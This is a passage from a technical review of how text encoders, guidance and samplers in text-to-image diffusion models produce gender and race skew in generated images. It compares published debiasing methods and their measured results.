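The text encoder could contribute more to the skew than the last row of the table shows. Seshadri and colleagues excluded occupations whose majority differed between training and generation, so they would have dropped a job that a skewed embedding shifted from 55% women in the data to 45% in the images. The average can also hide errors in opposite directions, because an occupation that the model moves towards balance offsets one that it moves further from it. The sentence encoder may also encode stereotypes and select captions whose pictures are more stereotypical than the rest, which would make the amplification look smaller.

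The test with captions as prompts is also the easiest possible case, because the network had usually seen each caption with one particular picture, and even captions without gender words may mention a beard or a type of clothing. A short neutral prompt leaves far more for the network to fill in. Seshadri and colleagues say they can't isolate the contribution of CLIP's text encoder.

### Diffusion models with no text input

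A model that takes no prompt has no prompt embedding, so any skew in its images must come from somewhere else. In *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, Perera and Patel (2023) trained such models on two sets of face photographs and generated as many faces as there were training pictures. With FFHQ, a set of 70,000 faces, women made up 55.3% of the training data and 58% of the generated faces. With a set of 28,760 Black and White faces from FairFace, the share of White faces rose from 57.5% to 66%, and the share of men rose from 51.4% to 54%.

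With samples this large, chance explains almost none of these differences. Labelling might explain some of them, because the training shares come from labels on real photographs, while a classifier labelled the generated faces.

Perera and Patel also trained models on balanced subsets of 300 to 10,000 pictures. With equal numbers of Black and White faces, the diffusion models generated mostly White ones, and the skew was most extreme at 5,000 and 10,000 pictures. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator, stayed close to an even split on the same subsets. This is weak evidence that diffusion itself causes the skew, because the diffusion models at those two sizes performed poorly, with an FID between 89 and 106, compared with 17 to 28 for the GANs (lower is better). The direction of the skew also varied with the size of the training set. On balanced subsets of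 FFHQ, the diffusion models generated mostly women after training on 300 or 10,000 pictures and more men after training on 1,000.

*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) later reported much smaller shifts. The researchers trained diffusion models that take no text input on CelebA, a set of over 200,000 celebrity photographs, and used the same classifier on real and generated faces so that its errors would largely cancel. For attributes with a fairly clear boundary, such as "male", the share of faces with the attribute differed between the real and generated sets by 0.71 percentage points on average. For attributes that come in degrees, such as "young" or "smiling", the average difference was 3.25 points.

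The classifier partly explains why the second figure is larger. Many faces lie near its line between "young" and "not young", so a slight change in the faces moves a lot of them across it, while few lie near its line between male and female. Still, the 0.71 somewhat understates the shift in gender, because the same group includes rare attributes such as baldness, whose shares can't easily move by many points.

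Zhang and colleagues also found that a smaller diffusion model shifted the shares more than a large one. A GAN shifted them more than the large diffusion model did, whereas Perera and Patel reported the reverse. The most plausible reading of the two papers is that a weak network can add a skew of its own and that a well-trained one adds little. A well-trained network still reproduces the skew in its data.

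The implications for "a photo of a nurse" are less clear. CelebA has many pictures of both men and women, all faces in similar poses. A text-to-image model has to learn thousands of occupations, some from very few pictures, and may behave like the weak network for many of them.

### Tracing the skew inside the network

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, tried to find the layers of an MM-DiT where the skew forms. Their method, causal tracing, copies internal activity from one run of the network into another and observes what changes. It starts with two prompts that name the same occupation and differ only in the attribute, such as "a male nurse" and "a female nurse". The network generates an image for each from the same starting noise. It then runs the male prompt again, but at one chosen layer $l$ the researchers overwrite the output for the image tokens with the output from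 the female run. They do this only in the early part of sampling, while the time $t$ falls from 1.0 (pure noise) to 0.7. If the new image looks much more like the female nurse, the layer must carry information about the attribute. The score is

$$C(l) = 1 - \text{LPIPS}\big(x_l^{\text{patched}},\, x^{\text{target}}\big),$$

so it rises as the two images look more alike.

Averaged over gender and race pairs, the scores for FLUX.1-dev peaked sharply at four of its 57 layers (2, 18, 26 and 54). The peaks in Stable Diffusion 3 were less distinct, so the team chose the six highest-scoring layers (0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22). The word "sparse", which the paper uses for both models, fits FLUX better because those six layers are a quarter of Stable Diffusion 3's 24.

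Chen and colleagues then looked at attention in these layers. In the earliest ones (layer 2 in FLUX, 0 and 1 in Stable Diffusion 3), image tokens attend broadly across the picture, which they interpret as laying out its structure. In layer 18 of FLUX and layer 3 of Stable Diffusion 3, image tokens draw most strongly on the attribute word. They measured this by multiplying the attention an image token gives the word by the length of the word's value vector, which accounts for how much the word can add as well as how much attention it gets. In late layers, attention among the image tokens becomes broad again, which would spread the attribute over the picture. Layer 26 of FLUX doesn't fit this account, because its attention is weak. The paper's suggestion that the layers after it process the attribute without attention is a guess.

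These results concern only prompts that name the attribute. The tracing finds where "female" acts, but a neutral prompt has no such word to attend to. The network may well use the same layers when the prompt doesn't specify a nurse's gender, but the experiment doesn't test that. LPIPS also responds to any visible difference, so a layer could score highly for changing the background or the pose. And the influential layers are less distinct from the others than the peaks suggest, since steering randomly chosen layers of Stable Diffusion 3 also made the images more balanced, though less than steering the six did.

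### Does the image feed the skew back into the text?

Chen and colleagues argue that joint attention creates a feedback loop, in which a half-formed picture of a woman makes the text tokens for "nurse" more female, and those tokens then make the picture more female.

The test used Stable Diffusion 3 and three prompts per occupation: a neutral one, one with the stereotypical attribute and one with the opposite attribute. All three started from the same noise, and the text tokens were tracked through the network. Early in generation, the neutral prompt's text features became more similar to those of the stereotypical prompt than to those of the opposite one, and they stayed that way. The paper argues that if influence ran only from text to image, a neutral prompt wouldn't align strongly with either side, so the lean must come from the image.

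The reasoning fails if the encoder's output is already biased before any image exists, as CLIP's embedding of "nurse" is. If the text tokens passed through the layers without receiving anything from the image, they could keep that bias or even increase it. The encoder can also bias the text tokens through the pooled vector. The discussion of the test gives no figure for the bias in the encoder's output, so we can't tell how much of the later bias is new.

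Two further measurements would settle whether feedback from the image contributes to the lean. One is the same comparison at the input to the first layer, before the image can have any influence. The other is the same comparison in a run where the text tokens can't attend to the image tokens. If the lean were just as large in that run, feedback would not be contributing to it.

There is better evidence that the image can influence the text tokens. When the team steered only the image tokens, the text features moved towards the opposite attribute. This effect is causal, though unsurprising with joint attention, and it doesn't show that the image's influence on the text strengthens the skew in an ordinary run. Even if a feedback loop were proven, something would have to start it, and a small bias in the prompt embedding could do that just as well as a skew in the network.

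### What guidance does to the shares

Most systems don't follow the network's score for the prompt directly. During training, developers occasionally replace the prompt with an empty one, so that the same network also learns to generate images without a prompt. Classifier-free guidance then combines the two predictions at every sampling step. With $\varnothing$ for the empty prompt and $w$ for the guidance scale,

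$$\tilde{s}_t(x, y) = s_t(x, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\, s_t(x, y) - s_t(x, \varnothing) \,\big] .$$

At $w = 1$ this is the prompt's own score, and larger values overshoot it. (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, write the factor as $1 + w$, so their weight of 2 is a scale of 3 here.)

Since scores are gradients of log-densities, the combined score is the gradient of $\ln\big[q_t(x \mid y)^{w}\, q_t(x)^{1-w}\big]$. Suppose, as an idealisation, that sampling produces finished images with the corresponding density, and that the prompt changes the images of women exactly as much as the images of men. If $p$ is the share of women for the prompt without guidance and $p_0$ the share for the empty prompt, the share $p'$ with guidance satisfies

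$$\frac{p'}{1 - p'} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{w} \left(\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right)^{1-w} .$$

Take a prompt with 70% women, an empty prompt that gives an even split, and a scale of 3. The odds become $(0.7/0.3)^3 \approx 12.7$, which is a share of about 93%. The result changes a great deal if the empty prompt isn't balanced:

| Guidance scale | Empty prompt: 50% women | Empty prompt: 60% women | Empty prompt: 80% women |
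|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 78% | 58% |
| 3 | 93% | 85% | 44% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 93% | 21% |
| 7.5 | 99.8% | 98% | 7% |

The last column shows that guidance moves the share of women away from the empty prompt's share. If a prompt produces a smaller share of women than the empty prompt does, guidance reduces that share further, even when women start out as the majority. The common description of guidance as favouring the majority group is therefore not quite right.

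Guidance can also skew a prompt that is balanced without it. If "nurse" gives 50% women without guidance and the empty prompt gives 60%, a guidance scale of 3 lowers the share of women for "nurse" to about 31%. This can happen even when the training pictures for "nurse" are evenly split, the network is perfect and the embedding is equally far from both attributed prompts.

The example also shows why sampling does not account for a fixed percentage of the skew. When the empty prompt is balanced, the same guidance scale raises a 70% share to 93% but leaves a 50% share unchanged.

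Real samplers follow this formula only loosely. At each noise level, guidance combines two densities of noisy images. A consistent process would combine the densities of clean images and then add noise, which gives a different result because the order of blurring a density and raising it to a power matters. Guidance also produces noisy images unlike those used in training, and the network's estimates are less reliable on them. And "nurse" differs from the empty prompt in much more than gender. If it changes the clothes and surroundings of men more than those of women, guidance boosts the two groups by different amounts, which the formula doesn't account for.

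The amplification that Seshadri and colleagues measured provides a rough check on the formula. At the common default guidance scale of 7.5, the formula would make most moderately skewed occupations almost entirely one gender. The measured amplification averaged about four points over comparable captions, which suggests a much weaker effect in practice if the team used something like that default.

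### Measured effects of the sampler

Roos and colleagues varied the sampler while keeping each trained network fixed. Some of their models drew handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where the colour stood in for a demographic attribute. In one training set with two digits, 90% of the pictures of each digit had that digit's usual colour. The model produced the usual colour less often than this under weak guidance and more often under strong guidance. A model of young and old faces behaved similarly. Nearly all the young faces in its training data were women and nearly all the old ones were men (the share is 95% in the text but 99.5% in a figure caption).

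With ten digits and ten colours, however, Roos and colleagues report that strong guidance amplified vivid colours such as red and blue but made some others rarer, and that grey, the usual background for the digit 9, vanished. Grey is close to the average of all the colours, so pushing images away from the average pushes them away from grey. This result fits the formula above better than the idea that guidance always strengthens the most common attribute.

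For some runs of the two-digit experiment, the researchers approximated the score for the empty prompt by averaging the two digits' scores with fixed weights. The exact score would weight each digit by its probability given the noisy image. The two colours play symmetrical roles, so the approximation probably didn't favour either one, but the size of the effect may differ with a properly trained empty prompt.

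They didn't vary guidance on a text-to-image model. For those, the evidence is the drift in group shares that Kim and colleagues found.

Roos and colleagues varied the number of sampling steps on Stable Diffusion 2.1 for the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". As the number of steps increased from 6 to 250, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%. The share of women therefore fell from 5.1% to 1.3%, and the Fairness Score from about 0.10 to 0.03. Each setting had between about 670 and 7,100 usable images, so the difference is much larger than sampling error. Image quality, as scored by a model of human preferences, levelled off while the share of men was still rising.

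They explain this by arguing that using few steps causes numerical errors early on, which push some images off the most common path, and that later steps repair the quality without undoing the change. The small models support only part of this. For the digits, the number of steps mattered when the sampler added fresh noise along the way, but made almost no difference with a deterministic sampler. In Stable Diffusion it mattered with a deterministic sampler too, so something other than fresh noise must cause the effect there.

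If the most accurate sampler best represents what a network has learned, as they suggest, then 98.7% is the better estimate for this prompt at their guidance scale, and quick sampling makes the model look slightly more balanced than it is. Either way, comparisons between text encoders are hard to interpret unless the samplers match. None of these settings brought the lawyers close to an even split, so the number of steps is a much better explanation for changes in the skew than for the skew itself.

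### Early or late?

The point at which the sampler settles a person's gender also matters, because the prompt embedding can influence the outcome only until then. *LightFair* argues that this point comes late. The paper proves that denoising recovers low-frequency content (broad shapes and areas of colour) faster than high-frequency content (edges and fine detail). It then treats occupation as low-frequency and gender as high-frequency, so gender should emerge after occupation. In its sample images of doctors, gender is barely visible when 70% of the denoising time remains, and hair and facial features appear only later.

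The proof is about frequencies, so applying it to gender requires an assumption. Long hair, a beard or the outline of a body can be quite a large shape, while a stethoscope is small even though it is a cue for the occupation.

Chen and colleagues take the opposite view, that the early steps of sampling largely establish high-level attributes, so they trace only $t$ between 1.0 and 0.7. They base this view on earlier work on diffusion models and don't compare that window with later ones. Patching works inside the window, which shows that the attribute can change there, but it might also be able to change later.

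Roos and colleagues favour the early view, based on their results with digits. Fresh noise changed the mix of colours only at intermediate noise levels. The colour was apparently still undecided at the highest levels and was already fixed at the lowest. In the images they inspected, the background colour appeared before any other feature. But a uniform background is about as low-frequency as an attribute can be, so it would also appear first on *LightFair*'s account, and the result tells us little about gender.

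The most useful evidence comes from an experiment in *LightFair*, whose repair method starts sampling with the original text encoder and switches to a corrected one partway through. Switching in the later stages left the skew about as large as with no correction, because gender features had already formed and were hard to reverse. The paper recommends switching when three quarters of the denoising time remains, which is before gender becomes visible in its sample images.

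The two views conflict less once we distinguish when gender is decided from when it becomes visible. A noisy image can already be on course to show a woman while it still looks like a blur. On that reading, Chen and colleagues are closer to the truth about when an intervention has to happen, and *LightFair* is right about when a viewer could notice the result.

Timesteps can't be matched exactly across the models, because $t = 0.7$ in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 means a mixture of 30% image and 70% noise, whereas 70% of the denoising time in Stable Diffusion 1.5 corresponds to a different mixture. A direct test would switch the prompt from "male nurse" to "female nurse" at various noise levels in each model and count how many of the finished images show women.

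## Does correcting the prompt embedding balance the images?

Correcting the prompt embedding can work even if the embedding didn't cause the skew. If "nurse" produces mostly women because the training pictures do, moving its embedding towards "male nurse" could still even out the images. Researchers have tried removing gender information from the embedding, training the text encoder until the images come out balanced, and pushing the embedding towards a randomly chosen group for each image. Removing the information has had erratic results. The other two methods can bring the images close to balance without changing the denoising network, even though random choice leaves each image's embedding heavily biased.

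### Removing gender from the embedding

The oldest method is a projection, which Bolukbasi and colleagues had already proposed for word embeddings. Let $g$ be a vector of length 1 that points from "male nurse" to "female nurse", and let $n$ be the embedding of "nurse". The corrected embedding is

$$n' = n - (n \cdot g)\, g .$$

The corrected embedding has no component along $g$, so it is equally far from the two attributed embeddings if they have the same length. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) applied a refined version of this correction to Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*. Their matrix, which they fitted to 80 occupations, also maps pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" to nearly the same point.

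Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) tested this matrix on two versions of Stable Diffusion with 50 occupations in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*. They also fitted a second matrix to 1,000 occupations. Their bias score is the absolute difference between the shares of men and women, averaged over occupations. With two groups, the difference for each prompt equals $1 - F$. A score of 0 means an even split for every occupation, and 1 means that each occupation shows only one gender.

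| Model | Prompt | Unmodified | Matrix from 80 occupations | Matrix from 1,000 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | "A photo of a …" | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | "a photo of the face of a …, a person" | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | "A photo of a …" | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | "a photo of the face of a …, a person" | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

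The projection reduced the skew in four of the eight cases and increased it in the other four. With the longer prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the images for nearly every occupation showed only one gender. The matrix makes the distances only roughly equal for any particular occupation, but a rough correction should leave some of the original skew, not increase it almost to the maximum.

A likely reason is that requiring an embedding to be equally far from two points barely constrains it. A CLIP vector in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 768 coordinates, and this requirement removes only one degree of freedom. The denoising network can respond differently at each position in the remaining 767-dimensional set. The network also never trained on projected embeddings, so it has to extrapolate.

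Later methods try to choose the new position more carefully. Fair Mapping (Li, Hu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) adds a small linear network after the text encoder and trains only that network to map prompts into a less biased space.

*LightFair* adjusts the encoder itself. Write $c_i$ for the average CLIP embedding of pictures of group $i$, $s$ for cosine distance, $\bar{s}$ for the average distance over all groups, and $|A|$ for the number of groups. The main loss is

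$$\ell_o = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|A|} \sum_i \big[\, s(e(b), c_i) - \bar{s} \,\big]^2} ,$$

which for two groups is half the difference between the two distances. A second term makes each group's pictures match their own attributed prompt equally well, and a third keeps the neutral embedding near the centre of all the pictures. *LightFair* reports better debiasing on Stable Diffusion 1.5 than earlier methods, at a quarter of the training cost. For six occupations, the corrected encoder reduced both the gap in the text embeddings and the gap in the images.

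That result doesn't establish the paper's theorem that equal distances and equal shares are equivalent. The third term of the loss also affects where the embedding ends up, and that position may matter more than the equal distances. A good control would be to move the embedding to another point equally far from both groups and check whether the images stay balanced.

### FairImagen and its random noise

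Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, combine a projection with random noise. They start from prompts that name a group, such as "a lady playing computer", and look for a set of directions $P$ that solves

$$\min_{P^\top P = I} \; -\mathrm{Tr}(P^\top \Sigma P) + \lambda\, \|BP\|_F^2 .$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the prompt embeddings. If the embeddings are centred, each row of $B$ points from the overall average towards one group's average. The first term keeps as much variation between prompts as possible, and the second penalises directions that separate the groups. The method projects every new prompt onto the kept directions. It then adds noise to the pooled vector along the line from the overall average to a group's average, with a random size taken from that group's embeddings.

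In a test on Stable Diffusion 3, correcting the prompt embedding raised the Fairness Score for gender from 0.167 to 0.560 and for race from 0.193 to 0.389. The test covered 100 occupations, with 12 images per prompt, and used the face classifier DeepFace. Text alignment fell slightly, from 0.785 to 0.771 in the gender test and to 0.760 in the race test.

The gender result is better than it looks, because even a comparison method that wrote a gender into each prompt, in equal numbers, scored 0.732 instead of 1. Either the image model or the classifier must have made quite a few errors. Just adding "Please avoid gender bias." to the prompt scored 0.292.

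Most of the improvement seems to come from the noise, which randomly pushes the embedding towards a group. In a separate comparison of noise types, the full method scored 0.455 on gender. With the projection but noise in no particular direction, the score was 0.167, barely above the 0.136 for the original embedding. The size of the noise matters too, since random steps of a fixed size along the gender direction reached only 0.258. These results suggest that a neutral embedding does little for balance by itself, but the comparison has no run with the projection and no noise, which would test this directly.

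### Training the encoder on the images

Shen and colleagues use generated images to determine the correction, rather than specifying where the embedding should go. Their method generates a batch of images from a neutral prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability that each face is a woman's. The method then finds the smallest change that would balance the batch. Suppose four images of nurses have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60. For an even split, the smallest change is to turn the last two into men. In practice, the method averages over many random target splits and skips images whose target remains uncertain. Training adjusts the encoder to make those changes, with penalties for altering the rest of the picture or drawing unrealistic faces.

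Training on the finished image requires passing the gradient back through about 20 sampling steps. Each step depends on all the earlier ones, so the exact gradient contains products of many factors and explodes. Shen and colleagues solved this by treating the noisy image at each step as fixed when computing the gradient, which removes the products and keeps each step's direct contribution.

The experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 1,000 occupations for training and 50 others for testing. A separately trained classifier labeled the 60 images generated for each prompt. With the U-Net frozen, the gender score fell from 0.67 to 0.23, which means the average split went from roughly 84/16 to 62/38. With 60 images per prompt, a generator that drew men and women with equal probability would still score about 0.10.

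Five soft tokens did almost as well, with a score of 0.24. Soft tokens are learned vectors that take the place of words at the start of a prompt. The five tokens contain 3,840 numbers in total, and the rest of the model stayed the same. Every occupation used the same five tokens, so they can't simply have added a fixed amount of "female", which would have worsened the imbalance in jobs that already skewed towards women. They probably work more like an instruction, whose effect depends on the words that follow.

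This is the best evidence so far that the prompt embedding can control the shares of men and women in a full-size model's images. Training changed only the embedding, and one fixed embedding per prompt gave a mixture of men and women. This doesn't show that the original embedding caused the skew, or that the new one is equally far from both groups. Because the training rewarded balanced images, it may well have produced embeddings that counteract the skew in the data. Measuring the embedding's distance from each group before and after training would show whether it did.

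Correcting one attribute can worsen another. When Shen and colleagues trained on race alone, the race score fell from 0.42 to 0.12 (the maximum for four groups is 0.5), but the gender score rose from 0.67 to 0.74. Training on both together lowered the scores to 0.09 for race and 0.16 for gender.

The correction can also target an unequal split. In another run, aiming for 25% older people in every occupation raised the average from 20.2% to 24.8%. The larger change was in the standard deviation across occupations, which fell from 26 to 9 percentage points, because the original model had generated older people mostly in a few jobs such as senator.

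### Choosing an attribute for each image

A system can also balance a collection of images without making any single embedding neutral. Fair Diffusion, the 2023 method whose audit supplied the image counts for *MoESD*, checks the prompt for occupations on a list. If it finds one, it steers the image towards a randomly chosen gender, but it can't correct an occupation missing from the list. Weak Guidance, from *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), pushes the text embedding more gently towards an attribute, so the prompt keeps more of its original meaning.

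Suppose that a system replaces "nurse" with "female nurse" for half the images and "male nurse" for the other half. Write $p_F$ and $p_M$ for the images from these two prompts. The collection then has the distribution $\tfrac12 p_F + \tfrac12 p_M$, and

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\tfrac12 p_F + \tfrac12 p_M,\; p_F\big) = \tfrac12\, \mathrm{TV}(p_M, p_F) \le \tfrac12 .$$

The same holds for $p_M$, so the collection satisfies Kuchlous and colleagues' definition of representational balance with target shares of one half. Yet each image comes from an embedding that is identical to that of one attributed prompt, which is the most biased position possible.

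This doesn't contradict Theorem 4.5, which assumes that a neutral prompt has a single fixed embedding, but it does mean that an unbiased embedding is necessary only under that assumption. A system that always uses the same embedding for "nurse" can't balance its images if that embedding is nearly identical to the one for "female nurse", whereas a system that varies the embedding from image to image can balance them even if each embedding is biased.

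One might reply that the average embedding still has to lie in the middle, but that isn't necessary either. Suppose that the push towards "female" always gives a woman, while the push towards "male" gives a man only 60% of the time. To get an even split, the system should choose "female" for one image in six:

$$\tfrac16 \times 1 + \tfrac56 \times 0.4 = 0.5 .$$

The average embedding then leans heavily towards men.

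### How well random pushes work

Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, tested a simple version of this. They subtracted the embedding of a neutral prompt from that of the same prompt with an attribute, averaged the difference over ten occupations, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives an attribute vector $v$. For each image, the method draws an attribute at random and replaces the embedding $e$ with

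$$e' = e + \alpha v .$$

A vector from a single occupation worked poorly. One from "mechanic" alone left 96% of carpenters male.

The main test used 100 images of each of four strongly skewed occupations, a strength of $\alpha = 1.25$ and the FairFace classifier. The researchers adapted Chuang and colleagues' projection to the same models as a baseline. They report entropies, which make lopsided splits look fairly even, so the table converts them to the approximate share of the rarer gender.

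| Model | Occupation | Unmodified | Projection | Random gender vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | Firefighter | 11% | 30% | 50% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Mechanic | 1% | 28% | 50% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Flight attendant | 8% | 19% | 44% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Nurse | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Firefighter | 1% | 15% | 44% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Mechanic | 0% | 7% | 44% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Flight attendant | 0% | 3% | 8% |
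| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Nurse | 0% | 3% | 25% |

The random vectors did better in every row, but they didn't always overcome the skew. For flight attendants on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, about half the draws were presumably "male", yet only about 8% of the images showed the rarer gender. In a separate test on FLUX.1-dev that varied the strength $\alpha$, images of carpenters switched to women at about $\alpha = 0.75$, while images of nurses switched to men only at about 1.5. A fixed strength is therefore too weak for some occupations.

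Sambandham and Schön changed only the pooled CLIP vector. FLUX.1-dev also receives a sequence of T5 vectors, which stayed the same for every image, so any bias in them remained. In a system with two encoders, then, one can keep its bias while the images come out nearly balanced. A drawback of using a single vector for the whole prompt is that the change applies to everyone in the picture. For a prompt such as "a team of doctors", the method could produce an all-male team in one image and an all-female team in the next, which would balance the collection without any picture being mixed.

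Separate vectors for combinations such as "Black woman" also made the images more racially diverse. On FLUX.1-dev, the race entropy for nurses rose from 0.21 to 0.80, where 1 means equal shares of four groups. However, these vectors corrected gender less, and the rarer gender made up about 18% of images instead of 37%.

The researchers used three visual question-answering models to check whether the nurses still looked like nurses after the correction. The models' average confidence was 0.57 both before and after. For mechanics, it fell slightly, from 0.64 to about 0.60.

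### FairImagen and Weak Guidance on the same prompts

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the models, prompts and classifiers differ. Onoda and colleagues ran FairImagen and Weak Guidance on the same model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, as baselines for their own reinforcement-learning method. They used 200 occupation prompts of the form "a photo of the face of a …, a person" and generated 16 images for each. For both methods, they report the settings that gave the highest Fairness Score.

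| Measure | Unmodified | FairImagen | Weak Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, $F$ by FairFace | 0.494 | 0.516 | 0.738 |
| Race, $F$ by Qwen2.5-VL | 0.286 | 0.320 | 0.612 |
| Gender, $F$ by FairFace | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.734 |
| Text alignment in the race test | 0.222 | 0.152 | 0.156 |

Weak Guidance made the images considerably more balanced by race, while FairImagen barely changed them. The improvement with Weak Guidance was uneven. The share of faces that FairFace labelled White fell from 57% to 32%, while the Indian share rose from 6% to 20% and the Black share from 3% to 10%. The Asian share fell slightly, from 10% to 9.5%.

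Both methods lowered text alignment by about 30%, a large loss for FairImagen's gain of 0.022. In Fu and colleagues' own race test, alignment fell by only about 3%. Onoda and colleagues chose settings for fairness alone, so milder settings would probably preserve more of the prompt and balance the images less.

The scores in the gender row are pooled across prompts, so they may not rise even if a method makes the images of both nurses and mechanics more mixed. Fu and colleagues report a much lower baseline of 0.167, which suggests that they scored each prompt separately. That would explain how FairImagen could greatly improve gender balance in one test and slightly worsen it in the other.

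### Rewriting the instructions to a language model

Park and colleagues propose FairPro, a method in which the language model that encodes the prompt writes its own system prompt. FairPro first has the model identify stereotypes that the user's prompt might bring up. The model then writes instructions to keep what the user specified and vary the rest. For "a female data engineer", gender stays fixed while age and ethnicity can vary.

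In Park and colleagues' charts, correcting the prompt embedding lowers bias for both Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5 at every level of prompt complexity. Scores on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects in the right arrangement, fell slightly, from 0.877 to 0.874 for Qwen-Image and from 0.785 to 0.784 for SANA. Generation took 5% longer for Qwen-Image and 23% longer for SANA.

For plain occupation prompts, images from the same prompt also became less alike after the correction. Their average CLIP similarity fell from 0.871 to 0.744 for SANA and from 0.895 to 0.856 for Qwen-Image. Deleting the system prompt lowered it less, to 0.836 and 0.882. CLIP similarity depends on clothes and backgrounds as well as faces, so we can't use it to determine how much of the added variety is demographic.

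FairPro isn't designed to produce any particular distance between embeddings. It may work because the embedding of "nurse" moves away from that of "female nurse", or because the instructions add a request for variety to the embedding, much as the soft tokens seem to. If the model writes new instructions for each image, random variation between embeddings could also contribute.

### Ambiguous faces and lost meaning

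A neutral embedding can produce androgynous people instead of a mix of men and women. In FairImagen's example, a male firefighter generated without the random noise lost his beard and looked less distinctly male. Shen and colleagues noticed more faces that blended male and female features when they trained on occupations, sports and personal descriptions together.

The earlier example in which each image is a number, with women around +3 and men around −3, shows how this can happen. Suppose that the network responds to an embedding halfway between the two groups by averaging their scores:

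$$\tfrac12 \big[-(x - 3)\big] + \tfrac12 \big[-(x + 3)\big] = -x .$$

This is the score of a single bell curve around 0, so nearly every image falls between the groups. A network that had learned the mixture would produce two separate groups. Random pushes largely avoid these in-between images because each image is pushed in a definite direction.

Ambiguous faces can also inflate the Fairness Score. A classifier that can only label faces "male" or "female" may split the ambiguous ones about evenly, so the images count as balanced even though few of them clearly show a man or a woman.

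Corrections can also remove meaning unrelated to gender. Fu and colleagues found that keeping fewer dimensions in the projection tended to make the images more balanced but less faithful to the prompt. Part of the gain in balance may therefore come from making the prompt vaguer, since weakening the meaning of "nurse" also weakens its association with women. In Shen and colleagues' examples, the corrected model had more trouble depicting Snoop Dogg, and some faces and cartoons looked rougher. They caution that this is one author's impression of a small set of images.

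### When the context settles the attribute

Some prompts imply an attribute without stating it. In February 2024, The New York Times and The Verge reported that Google's chatbot Gemini had drawn Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Google didn't say in its explanation whether the tuning acted on the prompt, so the episode isn't evidence against any method described here. But a system that picks an attribute at random for every prompt about a person would make the same mistake.

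Fu and colleagues tested prompts such as "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France". Writing a gender into each prompt produced some women, while FairImagen's images stayed mostly male. The researchers describe this as respect for the context, but the projection removes the same directions from every prompt, whether or not an association is justified. A simpler explanation is that the denoising network associates popes with men so strongly that the correction can't overcome it. If so, these prompts also show that embeddings with little gender information left can still produce one-sided images.

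A stereotype can be just as hard to correct. The projection left FLUX.1-dev's nurses entirely one gender, although the word "nurse" doesn't rule out men. Telling a stereotype from a real constraint takes knowledge of history and of what the user wants. FairPro uses a language model that has some of this knowledge, but its rule protects only what the user specifies. For "a German soldier in 1943", it would still depend on the model to infer what the date implies.

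## Can images be balanced while the prompt embedding stays skewed?

Some debiasing methods leave the embedding of a prompt such as "nurse" unchanged. They instead change how the denoising network responds to the embedding, or adjust the partly denoised image. If these methods produce balanced images, then balance is possible even with a skewed embedding.

Shen and colleagues ran a test of this kind by freezing the text encoder and training only the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the same loss on the finished images that they used to train the encoder. They used LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a small correction $BA$, training only the thin matrices $B$ and $A$. On the 50 test occupations, the gender score fell from 0.67 to 0.22, which corresponds to an average split of 61/39. Training the encoder alone gave 0.23, and training both gave 0.17.

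This is a clean test because each prompt's embedding stayed fixed and a single fixed network generated all the images. Some of the improvement may not be real, though. For some images from the tuned U-Net, the classifier predicted one gender while the face looked like the other, and skin texture sometimes got worse. The network had apparently learned to alter details that influence a classifier. Its images also stayed closer to the originals than those from the tuned encoder, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.77. The network may edit faces neatly, or it may often change little besides the classifier's prediction. Shen and colleagues used different classifiers for training and evaluation, which reduces the problem, but only human labels would show how much of the improvement is real.

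### Rewarding a set of images

Onoda and colleagues also retrain the denoising network and leave the text encoders alone. Their method, MultiMaxPO, uses reinforcement learning: the model generates images, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring images more likely. A reward for single images can't express balance, because no single image is balanced, so MultiMaxPO scores a set. With $r_d(x_i)$ for the degree to which image $x_i$ appears to show group $d$, the reward is

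$$G = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \max_i \, r_d(x_i) .$$

The reward for a set of images is the sum of the highest score for each group. Suppose three images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 for "man" and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for "woman". The reward is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. It would be 1.5 without the first image, 1.6 without the second and 1.1 without the third. Each image's credit is the amount the reward drops when that image is removed, so the credits are 0.1, 0 and 0.5, and training mostly reinforces the one image of a woman. In practice, the method generates 16 images per prompt and averages these credits over many smaller sets of $k$ images.

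If every image clearly belongs to one group and group $d$ has a share $q_d$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \left[ 1 - (1 - q_d)^k \right] .$$

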